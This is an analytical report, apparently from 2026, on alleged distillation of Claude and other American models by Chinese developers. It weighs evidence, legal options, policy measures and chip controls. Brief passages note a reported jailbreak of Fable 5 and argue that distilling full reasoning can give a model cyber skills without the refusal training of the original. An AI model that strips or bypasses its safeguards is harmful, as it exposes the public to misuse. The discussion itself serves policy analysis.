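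If all of Alibaba's exchanges were like this, Claude would have written about 75 billion tokens in 3.8 million sessions. If Alibaba also extracted 1,000 tokens of reasoning per exchange, the total would be about 230 billion. The original figure in the trillions could be nearly right if Alibaba mostly asked single questions that needed very long answers. But Anthropic says the campaign targeted agent tasks and software engineering, which makes a lot of repetition likely.

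The agencies' advisory mentions only "billions of tokens" for all six companies combined. The agencies may have counted only the useful text or seen less of the traffic than Anthropic did.

Even 75 billion tokens is almost four times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, so Alibaba probably had more than enough text. Its gains would depend more on the quality of its questions, how it selected the answers, and what its Qwen models could already do than on the amount of text.

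### Anthropic's unpublished research

Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" from distillation in coding, agent tasks and reasoning, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It doesn't appear to have published the experiment, which would be some of the most relevant evidence in the dispute.

The claim is plausible, since Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to improve a model's mathematics. But "fewer exchanges" could mean a few thousand or a hundred million. Anthropic also doesn't say which student model it used, how large the gain was, or whether it lasted after RL. A gain in a model that had only been pretrained would be weak evidence that a model a Chinese developer had already trained extensively would improve too.

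Anthropic adds that better reasoning helps with tasks well beyond the ones in the collected exchanges. Kaunismaa and colleagues' results on related subjects support this, but they don't show how much a leading Chinese model would gain at programming, where the companies seem to have focused much of their effort.

Comparing the companies doesn't show an obvious effect either. In February, Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax's ECI rose from 146.8 that month to 147.8 with M3 in June, while DeepSeek's rose from 146.5 in December to 149.2 with V4 Pro in April. This is weak evidence, because the counts are incomplete and the models differ in many other ways. But if distillation were the main source of progress, MiniMax should probably have improved more than DeepSeek, since it had nearly 90 times as many exchanges.

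### Was Claude Fable 5 too late to help Kimi K3?

Moonshot had access to Fable 5 for slightly longer than the 15 days claimed by the employee whom Shen quoted. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended access for everyone on 12 June, after the US government imposed export controls on the model, and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot therefore had about three days of access in June and two weeks in July.

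At its average rate from May to July, Moonshot could have collected over 4 million exchanges in the time available, enough to be useful. But it would have had little time left to select the answers, continue training with RL and test the finished model. Lambert concludes that Fable 5, as a teacher model, "likely had no impact" on K3, while Mowshowitz thinks that much of K3's distillation from Claude probably came from Fable.

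Anthropic's September report fits Lambert's view better. It says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the only attempt to distill Fable it describes is Zhipu's. Moonshot also had much more time to learn from the Opus models it mainly targeted, since Claude Opus 4.6 came out more than five months before K3 and Opus 4.7 three months before. K3 may therefore have benefited from other Claude models' outputs even if Fable 5 contributed nothing.

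The agencies' claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on GPT-4o data is easier to test. K2's ECI was 140.6, while no version of GPT-4o scored above 129.4. A model can outperform the one whose outputs it was trained on, and GPT-4o's answers may have helped K2 with style or particular tasks, but most of K2's ability must have come from somewhere else.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds a possible sign of copying in K3's weak cybersecurity results. Anthropic blocks many requests about hacking, so text collected from its Claude models would contain few examples of it. A model trained on that text might do well at ordinary programming but badly at hacking.

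The same pattern could appear if Moonshot didn't train K3 much on cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 also fits the theory poorly. Anthropic accuses its developer, Zhipu, of distilling Claude too, but GLM-5.2's cybersecurity skills were, if anything, better than its general ability would suggest. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that UK AISI found GLM-5.2 was closest to Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of 70 narrow cybersecurity tests, while on the ECI it scores three points below Opus 4.6.

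### Other ways to catch up

Any explanation of Chinese developers' progress has to account for how much less computing power they use than American developers do. Epoch AI says that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It also estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

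Chinese developers may have more chips than the official restrictions suggest. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that smuggling networks have supplied them with banned Nvidia chips, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's GB300s. More chips would help explain how Moonshot built Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, compared with about a trillion for K2.5. Larger models usually perform better, and Mowshowitz isn't sure that K3 performs better in practice than its size would predict.

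Chinese researchers have also found ways to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek developed the RL method GRPO and a form of attention called MLA, and Moonshot's K3 uses the company's own attention design. But Epoch AI doubts that original research explains how developers with few chips keep up. Testing new ideas takes chips too, and American companies pay junior researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI thinks companies with more computing power probably discover new methods faster.

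Repeating a discovery is easier than making one. After OpenAI showed with o1 that a model could learn to reason at length, several other companies built reasoning models within months, sometimes with much less computation. They didn't need to see o1's hidden reasoning to know that the approach worked. DeepSeek then published its own method, which other Chinese companies could follow. But American companies can read the same papers, so published methods don't help only the companies that are catching up.

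MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that they still have to do much of the research themselves, even with published methods and answers collected from other models. If a company could get a competitive model just by training on Claude's answers, it would have less reason to run so many experiments.

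People could also have written some of the examples. Millidge points out that American developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for experts' worked solutions. China has plenty of experts who could do the same job, but collecting a model's answers is far cheaper and easier. On this view, distillation mainly saves money, at least on tasks that human experts can do well. Millidge's own company, Zyphra, also trains on other models' outputs for this reason.

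Some of the apparent progress may come from tuning models to well-known tests. Lambert says the way Chinese companies approach benchmarks makes their models look a little closer to the American leaders than they are. This could explain part of the difference between K3's results on the Artificial Analysis index and on FrontierMath. But American developers are tempted to do the same, and Chinese models also improved on CAISI's private tests.

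### Why a narrowing gap doesn't reveal its cause

Large-scale copying and Chinese progress happened at the same time. Even SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, warns that "convergence does not establish causation", because benchmark scores can't separate a developer's own work from what it gained by copying.

The campaigns that the government describes also began too late to explain Alibaba's catch-up between June and September 2024. The agencies trace the campaigns back to at least late 2024, but by September Qwen2.5-72B was only three or four months behind on the ECI, compared with more than 14 months for Alibaba's best model in June. Chinese developers may well have trained on ChatGPT's answers before then, as many researchers did in 2023, so the timing doesn't rule out an earlier effect.

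Since then, the delay has varied without a clear trend, even as the reported number of exchanges grew. Chinese models were one to four months behind in January 2025, about seven in November, and four to five in July 2026. Copying may still have helped, because the American companies were also improving quickly and Chinese models might have fallen further behind without the copied answers.

The gap can also narrow because American releases slow down. It fell by three points between Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, as the best Chinese score rose by 3.8 points and the best American score rose by 0.8. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, the American score would have risen by about 2.2 points in those 58 days. The American slowdown therefore accounts for roughly half of the narrowing, and Moonshot could not have caused that slowdown by learning from Claude.

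American companies may also have had stronger models that they hadn't released. scaling01 suspects that companies held some back because of legal uncertainty over the models' cyber abilities. If so, tests of public models would make Chinese companies look closer to the American ones than they were.

Forecasts aren't a reliable guide to what Chinese developers could have done without distillation. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hadn't expected a Chinese model as good as Moonshot's K3 for another six months. Distillation may have brought it forward, or Amodei may have underestimated Chinese research or Moonshot's supply of chips.

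### How large could the effect be?

American models improve by 14 points a year on the ECI, so one point equals about 26 days of American progress. If K3 would have scored one point lower without American models' outputs, those outputs saved Moonshot about a month. If it would have scored five points lower, they saved over four months, and without them K3 would have been twice as far behind Fable 5.

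DeepSeek's models suggest a rough upper limit on how much American models' outputs could have helped. V3 and the original R1 started from the same base model, but R1 scored 6.6 points higher, largely because of its reasoning training. That gap is equivalent to nearly six months of progress. If American reasoning traces had supplied the whole improvement, they would have saved DeepSeek about that much time, but R1-Zero shows that DeepSeek could achieve much of the improvement without them. The limit could be higher for newer models, since developers now put more work into the stages after pretraining.

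Epoch AI's estimate also allows for a large effect. If distillation reduces the computation a developer needs by a factor of k, it makes up

$$\frac{\log k}{\log 10}$$

of a tenfold disadvantage, measured in proportional terms. A twofold saving makes up 30% of it, a threefold saving 48% and a fivefold saving 70%. At the upper end, distillation would be one of the main reasons that Chinese developers have kept up with so few chips.

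But the evidence for such a saving is thin. It includes small Qwen models that learned from R1, and OpenAI's "mini" models, which learn from larger ones. In both cases the developer owned the teacher model and could use its full reasoning. Distillation is harder for a company that collects answers through a proxy, and a model that is already strong gains less from it. Epoch AI also treats Olmo 3's sixfold saving in training text as an upper limit, because distillation was only one part of the method that produced it.

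At the lower end, the effect on general ability could be close to zero if the collected answers only replaced examples that the company could have produced itself or taken from an open-weight model. Even then, they could have made a real difference to a particular skill. In early 2026, Lambert thought that Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts were unusually valuable because it was better than any other model at long agentic tasks. He expected that advantage to fade within a few months as other models caught up.

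## Would closing off access slow Chinese developers?

Closing off access would probably slow some Chinese developers by a few weeks to about half a year, if American models' outputs have helped them as much as the evidence allows. But nobody has found a way to close it off completely. Chinese developers already get around the providers' bans, and the main bill against distillation still wasn't law in mid-November 2026.

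### Bans and terms of service

OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there either, and in September 2025 it extended its ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by companies in regions it doesn't serve.

These bans have created a busy resale market. ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI* describes a congressional investigation that found sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, offering access to Claude for a fraction of the official price. The top listings showed 50,000 transactions. The investigators also found about 11,000 modified copies of two free programs that reroute requests to American models. The operators who build services on these programs had customers including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and two leading Chinese universities.

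The rule against building competing models applies to customers everywhere, but Nathan Lambert writes in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects) that providers have mostly not enforced it. Before the recent Chinese cases, he knew of only one prominent company that had lost access. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Musk answered, "Partly." Lambert's own team used a mix of open and closed models to train Olmo.

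Enforcement has become stricter. On 20 November, OpenAI described its efforts in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI bans thousands of coordinated accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others. The bans make copying more expensive, but their number also shows how easily copiers can get new accounts.

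### What Washington has done

In a White House memo on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with American companies, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold those organisations accountable. The memo imposed no penalties. He also accepted that legitimate distillation is an essential part of AI development, as Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points out.

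The day before, a House committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which would create a public list of organisations that extract capabilities from American models and provide a basis for sanctions. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass the bill. It also called for the accused developers to be put on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that requires American suppliers to get a licence.

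A newer and much milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST, the US standards agency, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

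The government has also restricted access to a model directly, though apparently not because of distillation. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the private letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) attributes the letter to concern about a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards.

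| Measure | What it does | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' regional bans | Refuse service to China and Chinese-owned companies | In force |
| Terms against building competitors | Let a provider close a customer's account | In force, rarely enforced before 2026 |
| Kratsios memo | Plans information-sharing and possible penalties | Issued 23 April |
| H.R. 8283 | Would list copiers and support sanctions | Approved by a House committee; not law by mid-November |
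| Entity List sanctions over distillation | Would require licences to supply the accused companies | Supporters still calling for them in mid-November |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Would set voluntary standards | Announced in October |
| Commerce Department letter on Fable 5 | Restricted foreign access | Access restored 1 July |
| Vetted access to Anthropic's Mythos models | Keeps the strongest models from the general public | Anthropic's own policy |

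Limiting the strongest models to vetted customers is probably the most effective of these measures, since Anthropic reported no attempts to distil Mythos. But the protection lasts only until the company widely sells that model or a similar one, which copiers can then try to distil.

### Which law does a copier break?

American officials call the campaigns theft, but it isn't clear which law a developer breaks by training on another model's answers. Fudan University's memo says that no court has set a clear precedent on whether this infringes intellectual property.

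Copyright offers the providers little help. American law generally protects only works with a human author, so text that a model writes by itself has little or no protection. A copyright claim could also backfire, because the providers face lawsuits over their own training data. In June 2025 a California court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, though it let authors pursue Anthropic over pirated copies, and Anthropic later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. If training on copyrighted books can be fair use, it is hard to see why training on uncopyrighted model output would be illegal.

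Trade secret law is more promising, but a claim depends on how well the owner guarded the information and how the rival obtained it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act forbids acquiring secrets by misrepresentation but allows reverse engineering. An answer that Anthropic sells to any customer is hard to call a secret. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate because the provider encrypts it, and a developer who opens accounts under false names to extract it may have acquired it by misrepresentation. The developer could reply that it was only studying how a product behaves.

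The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. It applies more clearly to someone using a stolen access key than to a paying customer who breaks the provider's rules. Breach of contract is the easiest claim to understand, but a provider would have to prove who was behind a false name and then collect damages from a company that may have few assets in the United States. In practice, providers mostly close the accounts.

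*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the White House considers both acts inadequate against large-scale extraction. H.R. 8283 would fill some of the gap, but 何 also reports concern that its definition of extraction relies too much on breaches of the terms of service. Providers write those terms and can change them at any time, so a private company could end up deciding what the government punishes. Critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction.

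They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company on the list. Otherwise the government could rely on the providers' word alone. The wrong dates in September's joint advisory are a good reason to require this.

### What a developer could use instead

A developer that lost access to Claude and GPT would have several substitutes, some of which it already uses.

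A Chinese developer without access to deployed models could pay people for training data instead. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Some of these data companies sell practice environments for reinforcement learning as well as experts' worked solutions. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American policymakers have overlooked these sales while concentrating on chips.

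Washington could stop the sales fairly easily, because the vendors are identifiable American companies. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) reports that Congressman Michael McCaul wants vendors to choose between US government contracts and Chinese customers linked to the military. Mercor, one of the vendors, earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from China, so it would have little reason to resist.

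Chinese data vendors might then take over. Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of China's leading AI laboratories, wrote in his newsletter Interconnected around June that China had no full-fledged data industry. One team had tried local vendors and found the quality poor. But Xu thought China could solve this problem far more easily than it could make its own machines for printing advanced chips, because the data business needs little capital and would grow once there was demand.

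By November the industry was growing quickly. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes UniPat, a company less than a year old that was reportedly raising about $300 million from investors including Alibaba and Tencent. Buyers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a record of how someone used a piece of software, and up to about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. Quality is still a problem, and some AI developers have blacklisted vendors after testing their data.

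At seven yuan to the dollar, 10,000 of the cheaper records would cost between $1.4 million and $4.3 million. Zhang and colleagues paid $173 for the same number of answers from GPT-5.4 mini. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a record of somebody's work can contain much more than one answer, but it shows why distillation is tempting. Still, a company like Moonshot, which 硅星人 says is worth $50 billion, could afford the human records.

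A developer could also train a new model on the output of its own earlier models, as DeepSeek did when it used R1-Zero's solutions to train R1. A newer version of this method starts by training several specialist models. According to Lambert, Microsoft made MAI-Thinking-1 by training three specialists with reinforcement learning, each on a different kind of task, then training one model on all their reasoning traces and finishing with more reinforcement learning. A Chinese developer can use the same method without anyone's permission, though it has to supply the computing power for every specialist.

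Other companies' open-weight models are the cheapest replacement, and no regional ban can stop Chinese developers from learning from them, because anyone can download them. Lambert argues that these models are now strong enough that developers no longer need Claude or GPT as a teacher. They also output their full reasoning, which closed-model developers now hide. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *Podcast #21*, put the best Chinese open-weight models four to six months behind the best closed ones. They also discuss Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December, which is level with closed models from about six months earlier.

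The developer would lose access to models with abilities that no open model has yet, which it could use both to train its own models and to do other work. This would matter most in subjects where American models have a large lead.

Finally, the developer would keep the transcripts it had already collected. Alibaba could continue training on whatever it saved from its 151 million exchanges, although the older answers would become less useful as its own models improved. It could also buy transcripts of other people's conversations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) notes that such purchases are harder to stop than direct attacks.

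Xu expects a cut-off to be a "temporary setback" for some companies. He thinks independent developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would suffer most, because Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi can train on data from their other businesses. Anthropic had publicly accused only independent companies when he wrote this, but it has since accused Alibaba and Xiaomi too. Shopping and phone data evidently don't replace long programming sessions with Claude, so a cut-off might hurt the big companies more than Xu expected.

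Fudan University's memo argues that distillation can't replace the research behind Chinese models, but it predicts that American restrictions will create a short-term shortage of high-quality synthetic data and make the later stages of training more expensive. It also predicts that developers will respond in the longer term by doing more research of their own.

### Answers compared with chips

Losing a teacher and losing chips would probably slow a developer in different ways. Suppose a Chinese developer is L₀ months behind the American frontier. Without American answers, each of its models starts out worse, which costs it s months. A shortage of chips reduces the pace of its research by a fraction p, so it falls further behind every month. After t months the total delay is roughly

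$$L(t) = L_0 + s + pt.$$

If a developer that starts five months behind loses answers from American models that would have saved it three months, it will be eight months behind and stay there. If it keeps the answers but a chip shortage slows it by 20%, it will be eight months behind after 15 months and nearly ten months behind after two years.

The real difference is more complicated. Losing Claude's help with programming would also slow research, which adds to p. A developer that falls further behind also has more published work to learn from, so the delay probably wouldn't grow forever. Chinese models have stayed within about seven months of the frontier on average, even though the United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022.

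Part of the reason may be that the chip restrictions have had gaps. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes how the United States reopened a way for Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in January 2026. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip and its supporting equipment use 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips.

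The Commerce Department closed much of the rental loophole on 19 November. Its export office said companies shouldn't be able to avoid the restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Under the new rule, data centres need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies. Existing customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or lose access. SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business.

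Restricting remote access to chips and models raises a similar legal problem for both, because export law traditionally covers goods and a remote login doesn't ship any. In January the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access. The Senate hadn't voted on it by the summer, according to Gear Live. The November rule avoids part of the problem by regulating what data centres do with the chips.

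Chips are in some ways easier to control than a model's answers, because only one company can use a chip at a time and a large data centre is hard to hide. A saved transcript costs nothing to copy, so one collector can sell it to every developer in China. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, thinks chips are the real constraint. Lambert quotes him as saying that Moonshot is probably as skilled as the American laboratories but has a "big deficit in compute". If he is right, effective chip controls should slow Moonshot more than losing access to Claude would.

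The two restrictions also affect each other. A Chinese developer with fewer chips has more reason to use Claude secretly, and one without access to Claude needs more of its own chips to generate training examples. Tighter chip controls may therefore increase the demand for distillation and also make a loss of access more damaging.

### The case for restriction

Supporters' simplest argument is that a company has less reason to spend billions of dollars training a leading model if a rival can cheaply copy part of the result. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that China can stay six to twelve months behind for 5% to 10% of the cost. He fears that China will save its money until the American industry falters, then overtake it.

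Harrigan gave no source for that percentage, and Chinese companies also spend less because they can't buy as many chips. But the incentive he describes is real. A provider can lose customers while it is still ahead, since many will accept a slightly worse model at a much lower price.

Supporters also worry about safeguards. Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign developers strip out security protections, and OpenAI makes a similar argument. In an experiment that 新智元 describes, OpenAI trained versions of the same student model on either a strong teacher model's exact reasoning or its summaries and answers. The versions trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. A distilled model could therefore gain dangerous skills without the training that teaches the original model to refuse harmful requests.

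This is a good reason to protect the reasoning, but the risk also exists without distillation. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model to weaken its safeguards, even if its developer copied nothing. It is also uncertain how much harm has resulted so far. Lambert argued in October that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was as capable at hacking as the Mythos model that had alarmed security experts in April, and that little seemed to have changed in the month since GLM-5.3's release. He admitted he was nervous about this judgement, and he has an interest in the answer because he builds open models himself.

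Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, made the military argument to Congress in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026). He said that stolen American technology feeds the Chinese military, and that Iran had attacked American forces with weapons that used Chinese AI. But that passage doesn't connect the weapons to distillation. It is easier to defend the more general argument that if distillation improves Chinese models, the Chinese military can use the improved models too.

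Mahmood also argued that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind so consistently that distillation is the likely explanation. But companies that follow published research could also stay a few months behind, and the gap has varied from 4 to 14 months, according to the Epoch AI analysis he cites for the seven-month average. Mahmood conceded that it is "hard to estimate" how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

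Even a short delay could be useful. Harrigan's co-sponsor, George Whitesides, says every month gained gives the United States more time to build safeguards. How much this helps depends on whether American companies use the time for safety, which a law against distillation wouldn't require.

### Who else would pay

A broad law could harm American researchers more than Chinese companies. Lambert worries that politicians will treat all distillation as suspicious, although universities and small companies depend on it. Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models. If Congress punished companies for using models that had learned from Claude, Nvidia and many smaller developers could face legal trouble even if they had never opened a false account. Lambert would rather call the Chinese campaigns "jailbreaking or abuse" than distillation.

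The government could also ban Chinese models outright. After Kimi K3 came out in July, the White House considered stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, according to Dagher. In May, Lambert warned that researchers had no immediate replacement and that building one would take at least six months. Since then, the gap between American open-weight models and the closed frontier has narrowed from eight or nine months to about six with Amazon's Ergo. A ban would still remove some of the strongest models that universities can run on their own computers.

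Closing off access would reduce ordinary customers' privacy, because a provider can't link suspicious accounts without analysing what people ask and who they are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about copying through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI bans whole networks of connected accounts, so an innocent customer who uses the same proxy service as a copier could lose access too. Restrictions on a whole model are even less targeted. Schneider's podcast carried a complaint in June that Canadians couldn't use Fable 5 while loopholes still let American chips reach China.

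Xu suggests that some distillation might help the United States stay ahead, because companies that rely on a teacher model never learn to lead. Lambert repeats the idea but treats it as a trade-off. The idea seems too optimistic, because Chinese companies do a great deal of their own research while they copy, and a student model trained further with reinforcement learning can do better than its teacher.

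### Beijing's threat of countermeasures

China's Ministry of Commerce first threatened to retaliate on 27 July, after American officials said that Chinese AI companies could face investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions (AsiaOne, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, 2026). The ministry repeated the threat on 9 September in its reply to the joint advisory. In the same statement, it offered "constructive and professional discussions" and noted that the two presidents had agreed to government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

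The ministry didn't specify the countermeasures, but an earlier dispute shows what they could be. On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its Entity List controls to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In November the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year, according to Squire Patton Boggs. Putting Alibaba or DeepSeek on the Entity List would be a similar step, and China could respond as it did then.

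Since September, American politicians have proposed more legislation, and OpenAI has called on Congress to act and strengthen export controls. But the main new restriction, the November rule on renting chips, was officially meant to close a loophole in the chip controls. Supporters of sanctions over distillation were still asking for them in mid-November, so China's September threat remains largely untested.
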